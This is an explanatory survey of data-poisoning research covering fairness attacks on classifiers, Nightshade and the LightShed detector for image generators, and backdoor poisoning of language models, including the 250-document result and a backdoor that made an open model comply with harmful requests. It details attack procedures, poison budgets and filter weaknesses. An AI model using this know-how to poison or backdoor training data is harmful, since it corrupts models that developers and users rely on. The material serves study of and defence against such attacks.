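Here $q$ is the share of people in the advantaged group, and $\bar d_{\text{adv}}$ and $\bar d_{\text{dis}}$ are the average distances of the advantaged and disadvantaged groups from the decision boundary, counted as positive on the favourable side. The expression after $\lambda$ is the covariance between group membership and that distance. Mehrabi and colleagues mostly set $\lambda$ to 1. With that value and two groups of equal size, the added term is a quarter of the gap between their average distances. If the averages are 1 and 0, the term equals 0.25. Lowering everyone's distance by 1 leaves it at 0.25, while raising the advantaged group's by 1 and lowering the other group's by 1 increases it to 0.75.

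They maximise this score with the influence attack of Koh and colleagues, using many copies of two poisoned examples, one from the advantaged group with a favourable label and one from the disadvantaged group with an unfavourable label.

The new objective changes which examples are worth poisoning. An attacker who only wants errors can mislabel people from either group, but widening a gap between the groups requires poisoned examples that link group membership with the outcome. Examples that push both groups the same way are wasted. In both studies, an attack designed only to raise the error had much less effect on disparity.

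### Anchoring attacks

The second method of Mehrabi and colleagues, the anchoring attack, doesn't need gradients and runs much faster:

1. The attacker picks two targets from the clean data, a person in the advantaged group with an unfavourable label and a person in the disadvantaged group with a favourable one.
2. The attacker adds poisons at or near each target, with the same group but the opposite label.
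3. The attacker moves any poison that the victim's outlier filter would reject to the nearest acceptable point.

Training on these poisons shifts the decision boundary, which changes the decisions for the targets and people like them. The random version of the attack picks any suitable targets. The non-random version picks the targets that have the largest number of close neighbours with the same group and label, so that each poison affects more people. However, it may need more poisons to outweigh those neighbours. If a model followed the majority among similar records, for example, an attacker would need 11 poisons to overturn ten approvals but only three to overturn two.

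In the experiments, each poisoned point started with exactly the same features as its target, so its features were those of a real person unless the filter forced it to move. *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, a replication by Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, describes the filters as centroid and slab filters, neither of which checks for a new link between group and label.

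### How much accuracy the attacker gives up

Solans and colleagues tested their attack on simulated data and on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, labelled by whether they were rearrested within two years. Their attacks increased disparity in both and affected accuracy less. The increase was larger in simulated data where the groups already differed more. There, the attack worked mainly by giving the privileged group undeserved favourable decisions, while wrong refusals in the unprivileged group became slightly rarer.

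An attacker with only a surrogate model and similar data also succeeded on COMPAS, but the results became erratic once poisons exceeded about 20%, and accuracy sometimes fell enough to reveal the attack. Poisons crafted against logistic regression also worked well against support vector machines and naive Bayes, but less well against decision trees and random forests.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested their attacks on the COMPAS dataset, a German credit dataset and a survey of drug use, with gender as the protected attribute. Their influence attack widened the gaps between groups most, and their anchoring attacks were subtler. Replications had mixed success. Nalmpantis and colleagues found that both kinds of attack affected fairness more than competing attacks did. Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues (2022), whose replication has the same title, could not reproduce the results from the original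 paper alone, and their partial re-implementation supported three of its five main claims. The journal marked a third replication, by Kirca, Hamerslag and colleagues (2022), as unsuccessful.

*Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) introduces a new attack and compares it with the anchoring attacks. Its proofs concern naive Bayes classifiers, which multiply the evidence from each feature. Suppose the clean data has 100 records, 25 for each combination of group and label. Being in the advantaged group is then no evidence for either label. If the attacker adds five advantaged people with favourable labels and five disadvantaged people with unfavourable ones, being in the advantaged group multiplies the odds of a favourable decision by 30/25, or 1.2. If the attacker adds 50 of each, it multiplies them by 3. Chan and Tong proved that if the attacker adds enough of these records, and their other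 features carry no information about the label, the classifier decides by group alone.

In practice, their attack trains a surrogate model, finds real people whose predicted outcome goes against this pattern, and adds copies of them with labels that fit the pattern. The next table gives the results for logistic regression on COMPAS when the attacker added as many poisoned examples as there were clean ones. The attacker generated 100 sets of them and chose one according to its effect on accuracy, on disparity or on both. All figures are changes in percentage points.

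| Attack | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random anchoring, chosen for accuracy | −0.3 | +15.5 | +33.6 |
| Non-random anchoring | −2.8 | +19.5 | +36.7 |
| Random anchoring, chosen for disparity | −13.4 | +60.8 | +66.5 |
| Chan and Tong's attack | −28.1 | +76.8 | +77.0 |

The first attack would pass almost any accuracy check, but the last one would not. Chan and Tong describe their method as stealthy, yet at this budget it reduced accuracy by 4 to 42 points across three datasets and four types of model. Extreme disparity has to reduce accuracy on this data, since a model that decided by gender alone would be right about 51% of the time on COMPAS, based on the dataset's counts. The budget is also very large, since half the training data is poison. On decision trees trained on COMPAS, the anchoring attacks slightly narrowed both gaps.

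Similar results exist for models that learn from networks of connected records. *Reassessing Fairness* replicated an attack that adds records to such a network, and confirmed that it widened both kinds of gap while leaving the models about as useful as before. The study only partly supports the claim that this attack is better than earlier ones.

### Choosing the group to harm

An attacker can also choose a group that is neither protected by law nor recorded by the victim. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied attackers who choose any set of similar people, images or texts and raise the model's error on it. Unlike a targeted attack, this attack must work on group members the attacker has never seen. It does not need the trigger that a backdoor uses.

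The attacker doesn't know the victim's training data but has a separate sample from the same source. The attacker can define groups by recorded attributes, such as race and age, or by clustering the sample in a surrogate model's feature space. The attacker then takes real examples from the chosen group, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training data.

The table shows the average results for the five worst-hit clusters in each dataset, when the attacker added about one poison for every clean example in the cluster. The error figures are increases in percentage points.

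| Dataset | Average number of poisons | Error in the cluster | Error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 181 | +61.6 | +1.3 |
| Photographs of faces | 38 | +38.5 | +2.9 |
| Census records | 45 | +34.3 | +1.4 |
| IMDB film reviews | 136 | +12.9 | +0.5 |

The poisons made up less than 1.1% of the poisoned training set in all three image and text datasets. However, Jagielski and colleagues identified the worst-hit clusters after the attacks, whereas a real attacker would have to predict which ones are vulnerable. The CIFAR-10 attack was also much weaker when the attacker clustered the data with a different type of network from the victim's, raising the error in the five worst clusters by about 16 points.

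Groups defined by recorded attributes were usually harder to attack, but the harm to them is easier to recognise. With two poisoned examples for every clean one, accuracy on the census records of Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. In the face dataset, accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 60% for one age group of Latino and Middle Eastern people. The drop was 40 points at all three poison rates tested, which suggests that this group had very few test images.

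Jagielski and colleagues then tested four existing defences. Two of them, TRIM, which removes examples with large losses, and Sever, which removes examples with unusual gradients, were given the exact number of poisons. Against the strongest attack on the face dataset, which raised a cluster's error by 48 points, TRIM removed the damage completely and Sever reduced it to 17 points. For another cluster, TRIM increased the damage from 24 to 26 points. As in regression, TRIM can fail when the model fits the poisons better than the clean examples.

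Activation clustering and spectral signatures did little better.

| Filter and dataset | Poisons removed | All data removed | Rise in the cluster's error, unfiltered | Rise in the cluster's error, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, faces | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 |
| Spectral signatures, faces | 45% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 |
| Activation clustering, reviews | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 |
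| Spectral signatures, reviews | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 |

On the face data, activation clustering removed every poisoned example, but the classifier's error on the targeted cluster barely fell. Jagielski and colleagues attribute this to the defense removing a quarter of the training data. On the review data, spectral signatures caught fewer poisoned examples than random removal would have.

They also proved that some learning methods can't resist these attacks. Suppose the data consists of $k$ separate groups and the method decides each group's label from that group's examples alone. The smallest group has at most $n/k$ of the $n$ examples. If an attacker adds the same number to that group with the opposite label, the method has no basis for preferring the clean examples. With 10,000 examples in 100 groups, 100 poisoned examples are enough. Real models don't follow this pattern exactly,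 and no group in the experiments fell to zero accuracy. The theorem also assumes that no person helps detect the attack. A victim with a carefully labelled validation set could notice it if the set covered the targeted group.

### Telling an attack from existing bias

A poisoned record in an anchoring attack can be a real person's record with the outcome changed. A prejudiced loan officer who refused that person would produce the same record. Solans and colleagues make a similar point about annotators who systematically mislabel images of people with a certain skin colour, and suggest that the attack they propose can also model the worst effects of such mislabelling.

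Clean data also often contains large gaps between groups. In the version of COMPAS that Chan and Tong used, 65% of one gender and 53% of the other had the label they treat as favourable. A victim who found a 13-point difference in a model's decisions could not tell from its size whether anyone had tampered with the data. Records of where each example came from might help if the examples responsible for the gap all arrived from one contributor or in one week. An earlier, clean copy of the data would help more.

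Crafted examples can also reduce bias already in the data. Nalmpantis and colleagues did this by reversing the sign of $\lambda$ in the influence attack. A filter that removed every example with a strong effect on the gap between groups would also remove these helpful examples.

### Fairness constraints

A victim can train the model under a constraint that limits the gap between groups, but has to measure that gap on data that may be poisoned. The smaller group is easier to distort. If a training set has groups of 900 and 100 people, adding 25 poisons to the smaller group makes them 2.4% of all the data but 20% of that group. Suppose they contradict the clean records so that no model can get below 20% error on the smaller group. The larger group's error must then be at least 10% if the constraint allows the groups' errors to differ by ten points, and at least 19% if it allows only one point.

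*On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020) found that tightening the permitted gap between groups from 0.1 to 0.01 made a model trained on the COMPAS dataset more vulnerable to poisoning. The attack distorted mainly the minority group's data. Training the model to equalise the groups then lowered accuracy for everyone, especially the majority. *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021) presents further attacks that can reduce both accuracy and fairness.

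How much accuracy a model loses to poisoning under a fairness constraint depends on the fairness measure. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) analyses models that can make some decisions at random. If an attacker controls a share $\alpha$ of the data, the loss under demographic parity grows only in proportion to $\alpha$, which is the best possible rate even without a constraint. For other measures, including equalised odds and calibration, the worst-case loss can grow in proportion to $\alpha$ or $\sqrt{\alpha}$, or stay large however small $\alpha$ is. If $\alpha$ falls from 4% to 1%, a loss proportional to $\alpha$ shrinks to a quarter, while one proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha}$ only halves. Earlier work that did not allow random decisions had found high vulnerability for several measures when group sizes were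 unequal.

*Like Oil and Water* (2025) examines whether poisoning defences conflict with fairness methods that protect a model's accuracy on minority groups (those with far fewer examples than average). A conflict is plausible because the examples a model fits badly include both poisons and unusual clean examples. A defence that filters out poisons may delete them all, while a fairness method that gives more weight to badly served groups may strengthen the poisons.

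The problem also occurs when several organisations train a model together. A participant can then corrupt the model updates it sends as well as its data. According to *Fairis* (2026), an attack by Kasyap and colleagues increased disparity by up to 90%, and FairFed, a training method designed for fairness, did not contain it. *Fairis* proposes a rule that limits each participant's influence, but notes that neither this attack nor another fairness attack had been tried against rules of this type. *Spattack* (2025) applies subgroup attacks to jointly trained recommender systems.

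### Audits by group

Measuring errors separately for each group can detect harm that overall accuracy hides. In the example of 900 and 100 people, suppose the victim tests the model on 200 people, 20 of them from the smaller group. The poisoned model would make about 14 errors and a clean one about ten, but a clean model would make 14 or more about 13% of the time by chance. Within the smaller group, the poisoned model would be expected to make five errors and a clean one only one, and a clean model would make five or more only about 0.3% of the time. If the attacker had instead chosen a subpopulation of ten people in the thousand, the test would include about two of them, too few to reveal the harm.

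The auditor also needs test data that the attacker hasn't touched. If the victim sets aside part of a poisoned dataset for testing, some of the test labels are wrong in the same direction as the model's predictions.

Audits are harder still when the audited company is the attacker. In one of Solans and colleagues' examples, a developer samples training data to bias a tool that predicts reoffending. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) found that a company that selects its own audit sample can choose one that looks representative and fair when the full dataset is neither. It recommends giving auditors access to the full data, and identifies larger samples as the most effective way to limit manipulation. A company can also pass the audit with one model and deploy another. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) calculated how much unfairness a company can always introduce after an audit of limited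 size. Larger audits and stricter limits on the permitted gap reduced that amount but did not eliminate it.

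## Nightshade and the poisoning of image generators

Artists who object to companies training image generators on their work can poison it before publishing it. Nightshade, a free program by Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and others at the University of Chicago, slightly alters the pixels of a picture of, say, a dog. People still see a dog, but a generator that trains on enough such pictures begins to draw cats when a user asks for dogs. The Chicago team described the method in 2023 and released the program in January 2024.

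A text-to-image generator learns from captioned images, most of them scraped from the web. Nightshade poisons this data to corrupt how the generator depicts one concept, such as the object "dog" or the style "fantasy art", whenever a prompt mentions it. Ordinary words in a prompt set off the error, so the attacker doesn't have to plant a trigger. The captions stay correct, which makes these clean-label poisons.

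### Why a single concept is vulnerable

Image generators train on hundreds of millions of images or more, but only a small share of them show any one thing. The Chicago team counted how often each of about 22,800 nouns appeared in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of about 600 million captioned images. Over 92% of the nouns each appeared in the captions of fewer than 240,000 images, or 0.04% of the collection. The team calls this concept sparsity.

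An image generator learns what to draw for "dragon" mostly from training images paired with that word or related ones. The poisons' share of a concept's images therefore matters more than their share of the whole dataset. If an attacker adds 1,000 poisons to 600 million images, they make up only 0.00017% of the dataset, but 0.4% of the images for a concept with 240,000 clean images and 17% for one with 5,000.

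### How Nightshade disguises an image

In outline, the published method has three steps:

1. The attacker chooses a concept to corrupt and an unrelated destination, such as "dog" and "cat". From a collection of captioned dog pictures, the attacker selects some whose captions a text model places close to the word "dog". A caption about a dog on a lawn suits the attack better than one about a family holiday that mentions the dog in passing.
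2. The attacker has an existing generator produce typical pictures of cats.
3. The attacker alters each dog picture until a surrogate model represents it much like one of the cat pictures.

The last step is a version of feature collision with a limit on the visible change:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \lVert F(x+\delta) - F(x_a) \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x+\delta,\, x) \le p$$

Here $x$ is the dog picture, $\delta$ is the change to its pixels, $x_a$ is the generated cat, and $F$ gives an image's position in the surrogate's feature space. The function $d$ estimates how different two images look to a person, and $p$ is the upper limit on that difference.

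A generator's typical cats resemble one another more than photographs of cats do. Poisoned images made using generated cats therefore push the model in similar directions, rather than largely canceling one another out.

The disguise works because many generators don't learn from pixels directly. Stable Diffusion, for example, first compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers, $z$. During training, the program mixes random noise $\varepsilon$ into $z$, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy version $z_s$, the noise level $s$ and the caption $c$:

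$$\ell = \lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_s, s, c) \rVert^2$$

To draw a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. If an altered dog picture compresses to numbers typical of cats, the network learns to produce those numbers for the word "dog".

The released program gives artists less control than the experimenters had. Artists apply it to their own pictures and, according to DailyAI, confirm a tag for each image before running it. They can't choose the most suitable captions from a large collection or ensure that a scraper keeps the tag with the image, so their poisoned images may be weaker than those in the experiments.

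### Laboratory results

The Chicago team tested the attack on four generators and 121 concepts. They trained one generator from scratch on a million captioned images. The other three, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, were already trained, so the team trained them further on 100,000 clean images plus the poison samples.

Fewer than 100 Nightshade samples were enough to control what Stable Diffusion XL drew for a chosen concept. TheBlaze describes one example in which the model drew dogs with too many limbs and cartoon-like faces after 50 poisoned samples, and dogs that resembled cats after 300. Simply captioning cat pictures "dog" also worked, but required many more samples.

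The damage spread to related concepts. With 100 poison samples, the attack succeeded about 85% of the time on the poisoned concept, 76% on the most closely related concepts and 5% on distant ones. Poisoning "fantasy art" also affected prompts that didn't contain the phrase, such as those for dragons or for paintings by the fantasy artist Michael Whelan. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, attribute this spread to the way models place related words close together. A company therefore can't protect a model just by blocking the poisoned word in prompts. When the Nightshade team poisoned hundreds of concepts at once, the model became worse at drawing things they hadn't targeted.

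The attack needed few poisons partly because the additional training used little clean data. A concept that appears in 0.04% of captions would have about 40 clean images among 100,000, so 100 poisons would outnumber them. In the full collection of 600 million, the same concept would have 240,000 clean images. The three finished models had already been trained on large collections, but the poisons appeared only in the small one. The result is most relevant to a company that updates an existing model with a small amount of new data.

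### Filters that missed the poisons

The team also tested whether a victim could filter out the poisons. One filter removed the images with the highest loss under a clean model. It caught 47% of the poisons and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean images. With 300 poisons and 100,000 clean images, that would remove 141 poisons and 10,000 clean images. The remaining 159 poisons were more than enough for the attack to work, and its success rate fell by less than five percentage points.

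Another filter scored how well each caption matched its image. It found most of the poisons in the simple attack, which paired pictures of cats with the caption "dog". It missed about half of Nightshade's poisons because the scoring model still recognized the altered pictures as dogs. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in caption matching when they tested it against other attacks on captioned images.

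These filters checked for general signs of a bad training example. They did not use examples of Nightshade's own output, which anyone can produce by running the program.

### LightShed

In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) ran clean images through Nightshade and similar tools to get pairs of clean and altered images. Subtracting the clean image from the altered one shows what the program changed, so they could train a network to recognise such changes in pictures for which they had no clean original.

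The network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and builds an output from the compressed version. An ordinary autoencoder tries to reproduce the image. Martin and colleagues explain that LightShed's is trained to suppress the content of the image and reproduce only the perturbation, $\hat\delta$. LightShed then calculates the Shannon entropy of this output, a measure of how varied its values are:

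$$H(\hat\delta) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of pixels with the value $k$. If the network finds no perturbation and returns a blank output, every pixel has the same value and the entropy is zero. If half the pixels are 0, a quarter are +4 and a quarter are −4, the entropy is 1.5 bits. LightShed flags images whose entropy exceeds a threshold and subtracts the estimated perturbation:

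$$x_{\text{clean}} = \tilde{x} - \hat\delta$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the published image. If a pixel has the value 124 and the estimated change is +4, the restored value is 120.

LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged none of the clean test images. At that rate, it would probably catch every one of 300 poisoned images. It could still make rare mistakes on a web-scale collection, but even if it wrongly flagged 0.03% of 600 million clean images, a company would lose 180,000 of them and keep more than 99.9% of its data.

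### Why a public tool is hard to hide

Attackers designed their poisons for spam filters after studying the filters, but an artist using Nightshade publishes an image first, and a company can then study the program for months before deciding what to do with that image. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), who studied how to strip protective changes from images, point out that someone protecting an image has only one chance. The University of Chicago team can improve its software, and its *Glaze* website lists an update to Glaze, the team's tool against style imitation, that resists a new attack, but an update doesn't help images that scrapers have already copied.

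The perturbation differs from image to image, so a company couldn't remove it by subtracting one fixed pattern. But Foerster said in Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?* that "it's still the same process that is applied". Martin and colleagues found that the changes made by Glaze and Nightshade have a regular structure that follows the content of the picture. Using both tools on one image made that structure easier to detect.

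More random changes would be harder to learn, but they would also be more likely to spoil the picture. According to MediaNama (2024), Nightshade's developers warn that its changes are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. Martin and colleagues report that pictures with flat shading are also among the easiest to clean by adding noise and then sharpening. Artists who work in that style therefore get the most visible damage and some of the weakest protection.

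A company may not need examples from the tool. Pleimling and colleagues gave altered images to ordinary image-editing models with a short instruction to remove noise. This removed the protection in eight case studies covering six schemes. Nightshade was not one of the six schemes, but the method did better than LightShed in tests on Mist, a tool against style imitation. The researchers also used two of the schemes to try to design perturbations that would survive the method, but failed. They suggest hiding changes in the broad, gradual variations of an image instead of its fine detail. However, a watermark that already does this stopped working when they cropped 0.7% of the picture.

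A private attacker with a new kind of perturbation would have an advantage over artists who use a popular program, since nobody could generate matching pairs in advance. The LightShed paper reports that a single model can recognise several known kinds of perturbation, but that doesn't show it would recognise an unfamiliar one.

### Poisoning as protest

Many artists see Nightshade as a response to losses they have already suffered. Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works* describes Mignon Zakuga, an illustrator who lost several prospective clients to generated images that often resembled her work. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* traces the idea for such tools partly to the artist Karla Ortiz, who told Zhao she would love a tool that made bananas appear whenever someone put her name in a prompt. Ortiz and two other artists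 later sued several companies that make or host image generators.

Artists can ask companies to leave their work out of training, but they can do little to enforce the request. In a University of Chicago podcast, Zhao called opt-out lists a "mirage of consent", because artists couldn't prove that a company had ignored the lists. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright holders, told Fast Company Middle East that opting out after training is like "putting the toothpaste back in the tube". Nightshade can't undo past training either. The Markup (2023) presents it as a defence against the use of images in new models.

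Some critics compare Nightshade to a cyberattack. Its developers reply that they aim to make unlicensed data expensive enough that companies will pay for licences, not to break models. That distinction is about intent, since the poisons raise costs only if they can damage models. They could also harm people who did nothing wrong, such as a research group that unknowingly uses a poisoned public dataset. Artists could reduce that risk by clearly marking altered images, but this would also make the images easier for companies to find.

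Plagiarism Today's *Poisoning the AI Well* (2023) argued that checking billions of images would take far more effort than poisoning a few. LightShed makes this economic argument less convincing. A detector that processed 100 images a second on one processor would need about 69 days to check 600 million images, or 17 hours on 100 processors. That would be a small expense for a company that can afford to train a large generator.

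Plagiarism Today also argued that a detected Nightshade image would still be a clear opt-out and could raise legal questions for a company that used it. If a company discards every poisoned image it detects, the artist's work stays out of the model, even though the poison has no effect. The artist loses that protection if the company instead removes the perturbation and trains on the image, but the company would then be overriding an objection it had detected, which might matter in court.

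LightShed's developers defend their work as a warning to artists. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) describes the existing tools as offering "a false sense of protection". The team told the tools' makers about the weaknesses and, according to the LightShed project page, shares its code only on request and for research. This limits casual misuse, but a company with its own researchers could build a similar detector from the published description and the free tools.

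### Evidence from commercial generators

In October 2023, MIT Technology Review reported that Nightshade could damage future versions of DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. But Zhao said it would be difficult to do real damage to large models trained on billions of images. There still appears to be no public evidence that Nightshade has damaged a commercial generator. The Chicago team tested it on real Stable Diffusion models, but they added the poisoned samples themselves and controlled the further training.

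By 2025, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times, but that figure combines the two programs and doesn't count the altered images that artists published, so it doesn't show whether Nightshade has affected image generators. To affect one, many artists would have to poison the same concept. To reach 1% of a concept with 240,000 clean images, they would need about 2,400 poisoned images that the company scraped and didn't filter out.

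Outsiders would struggle to prove that poisoning had affected a company's image generator, even if it had. Companies rarely disclose what they train on, and a generator can draw dogs badly for many other reasons. A useful test would compare concepts that artists had heavily poisoned with similar ones they had left alone, across versions of a model trained before and after the poisoning. Without the company's training records, outsiders would have to estimate how many poisoned images reached each version.

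By July 2026, protest poisoning had also spread to text. TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish* (2026) describes ShieldFont, a typeface by the Brazilian studio Seneda & Abrucio and the Danish type foundry Playtype that shows human readers the intended words but gives scrapers gibberish. Foley's *This free font "poisons" AI* (2026) presents it as a way to pollute unauthorised training, but a company could probably filter out gibberish much more easily than a sentence that reads normally. Other campaigners, including those behind Poison Fountain, want to corrupt language models themselves. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* warns that this could cause a lot of collateral damage.

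## Poison in the training data of language models

Companies train language models on text from a huge number of websites, including many that strangers can edit. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in models of four sizes, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. An attacker may therefore need no more poisoned documents for a large model than for a small one, while a filter would have far more text to search to find them.

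### Who can supply the text

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Training minimises

$$\ell(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Each token serves as the label for the tokens before it, so whoever writes a document controls both the inputs and the labels. This makes the distinction between clean-label and dirty-label poisons less useful for text. A reviewer can only judge whether a document looks suitable for training.

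Developers usually train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a much smaller collection, often a few thousand instructions paired with good responses, to turn it into an assistant or adapt it to a particular job.

Anyone who can publish or comment on a crawled website has some chance of adding text to the pretraining data. The routes into fine-tuning data are more limited. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) describe two. Some developers ask people to submit whole conversations, which lets an attacker write both the instruction and the response. Others keep people's conversations with a chatbot, so an attacker writes only the instructions. Developers also hire contractors to write examples. Souly and colleagues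 note that an attacker could infiltrate such a workforce, but that researchers know less about how practical this would be.

### Data that changes after the check

Outsiders can sometimes choose exactly which training examples to replace. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied image collections whose maintainers distribute only web addresses and captions, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Anyone who wants to train on such a collection has to download the images, sometimes years after the maintainers collected them, and the content at an address may have changed by then.

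An attacker can poison a dataset by buying expired domains that once hosted its images. For $60, Carlini and colleagues could have gained control of about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.01% of the total. They bought a few expired domains from each dataset they studied, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads over six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used this attack, and found none.

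Wikipedia, which many text datasets include, has a similar weakness. Its volunteers often reverse vandalism within minutes, but developers train on copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia makes on a regular schedule. If an attacker edits an article just before the copying program reaches it, the copy keeps the edit even after a volunteer reverses it. Carlini and colleagues used past edits to estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles this way. They made no malicious edits themselves. The estimate ignores bans on offending accounts and limits on how fast one person can edit, which would probably lower it a lot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

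Carlini and colleagues recommended cryptographic hashes for the image collections. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The maintainers publish the hash of each original image, and the downloading program discards any image that doesn't match. Six collections adopted hashes, and the researchers added the check as an option to the most popular downloading program. Three collections that appeared after the first version of the study still had no hashes.

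The check also discards a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. When a website resizes or recompresses a harmless image, the hash changes and the check rejects it. A hash that ignores small visual changes would keep more images, but an attacker could design a poison to match it.

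For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in a random order over 24 hours. If volunteers need 2.5 hours on average to reverse a malicious edit, this would protect about 89.5% of articles from such an edit, provided the attacker doesn't keep restoring it. Another option is to hold each copy for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits the moderators catch from 50% to 90%.

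Neither remedy suits a general web crawl, which has no trusted original to compare with and no moderators. Developers who use such a crawl have to rely mainly on filtering based on the text itself.

### The 250-document experiment

Earlier researchers usually expressed the amount of pretraining data an attacker could poison as a percentage. One study that Souly and colleagues cite assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. They tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents as the dataset grows.

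They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. For the two smaller models, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

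The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was meant to produce gibberish when the prompt contained a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. Each poison consisted of an extract from an ordinary document, the trigger, and randomly chosen tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it directly after pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests is harder to measure then, since a model without safety training may obey them anyway.

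The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is as unpredictable as if someone had picked each token at random from 50 equally likely ones. The attack failed with 100 poisons, but with 250 the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size.

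| Model size (parameters) | Usual amount of training text (tokens) | Share of tokens from 250 poisons | Result with 250 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | Success |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | Success |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | Success |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | Success |

The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training for each model size, after a similar number of poisoned documents. A plausible explanation is that the trigger doesn't occur in clean text, so adding clean documents does little to counter what the model learns about the trigger from the poisoned ones. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

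The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that the Wikipedia attack could poison 0.27% of Dolma, a public collection of pretraining text. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that share would be about 700 million tokens, nearly 1,700 times as much as the experiment needed. Even if Wikipedia's safeguards stopped almost all the edits, the rest could be enough.

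### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

In an experiment that took less compute, the researchers resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

The model also needed more poisons in total when each batch contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model must be updated on poisoned data a certain number of separate times, and a crowded batch uses up many poisons in one update. When whole batches consisted of poison, the backdoor needed about four batches, or roughly 4,100 poisons, whether Pythia had completed a quarter, half or nearly all of its original training. An attacker who scatters documents across the web would usually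 avoid this waste, because developers shuffle their data.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the German backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed an 80% success rate. The researchers also planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that made it comply with harmful requests. A hundredfold increase in clean data again made little difference.

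To describe the trend for GPT-3.5 Turbo, they fitted a formula to the success rate with $m$ poisons among $n$ examples:

$$\text{success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{m}}$$

As the attacker adds poisons, the exponent $0.9^m$ shrinks towards zero, so the success rate approaches 1. Solving for $m$ shows that the required number of poisons grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of $n$. By this formula, reaching a given success rate takes only about five more poisons with 100,000 examples than with 1,000. The formula is a rough guide. With its published, rounded coefficients, it predicts that 80% success takes 32 to 37 poisons, fewer than were needed in the experiments, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well.

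The victim's training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. One setting, the learning rate, controls the size of each training step. With 1,000 examples, lowering it to a sixteenth of its highest setting raised the number of poisons needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

### What a constant count means for a filter

If the attack needs a fixed number of poisons, a filter has to leave fewer than that number in the data, however large the dataset is. In the gibberish experiment, 100 poisons were too few. Suppose a filter aims to leave at most 100, and the ones it misses are as effective as any others. It then has to catch the following share:

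| Poisons in the data before filtering | Share the filter must catch |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

The attacker can therefore make up for a good filter by posting more documents. Ten thousand documents would still be only about 0.006% of the largest model's training tokens.

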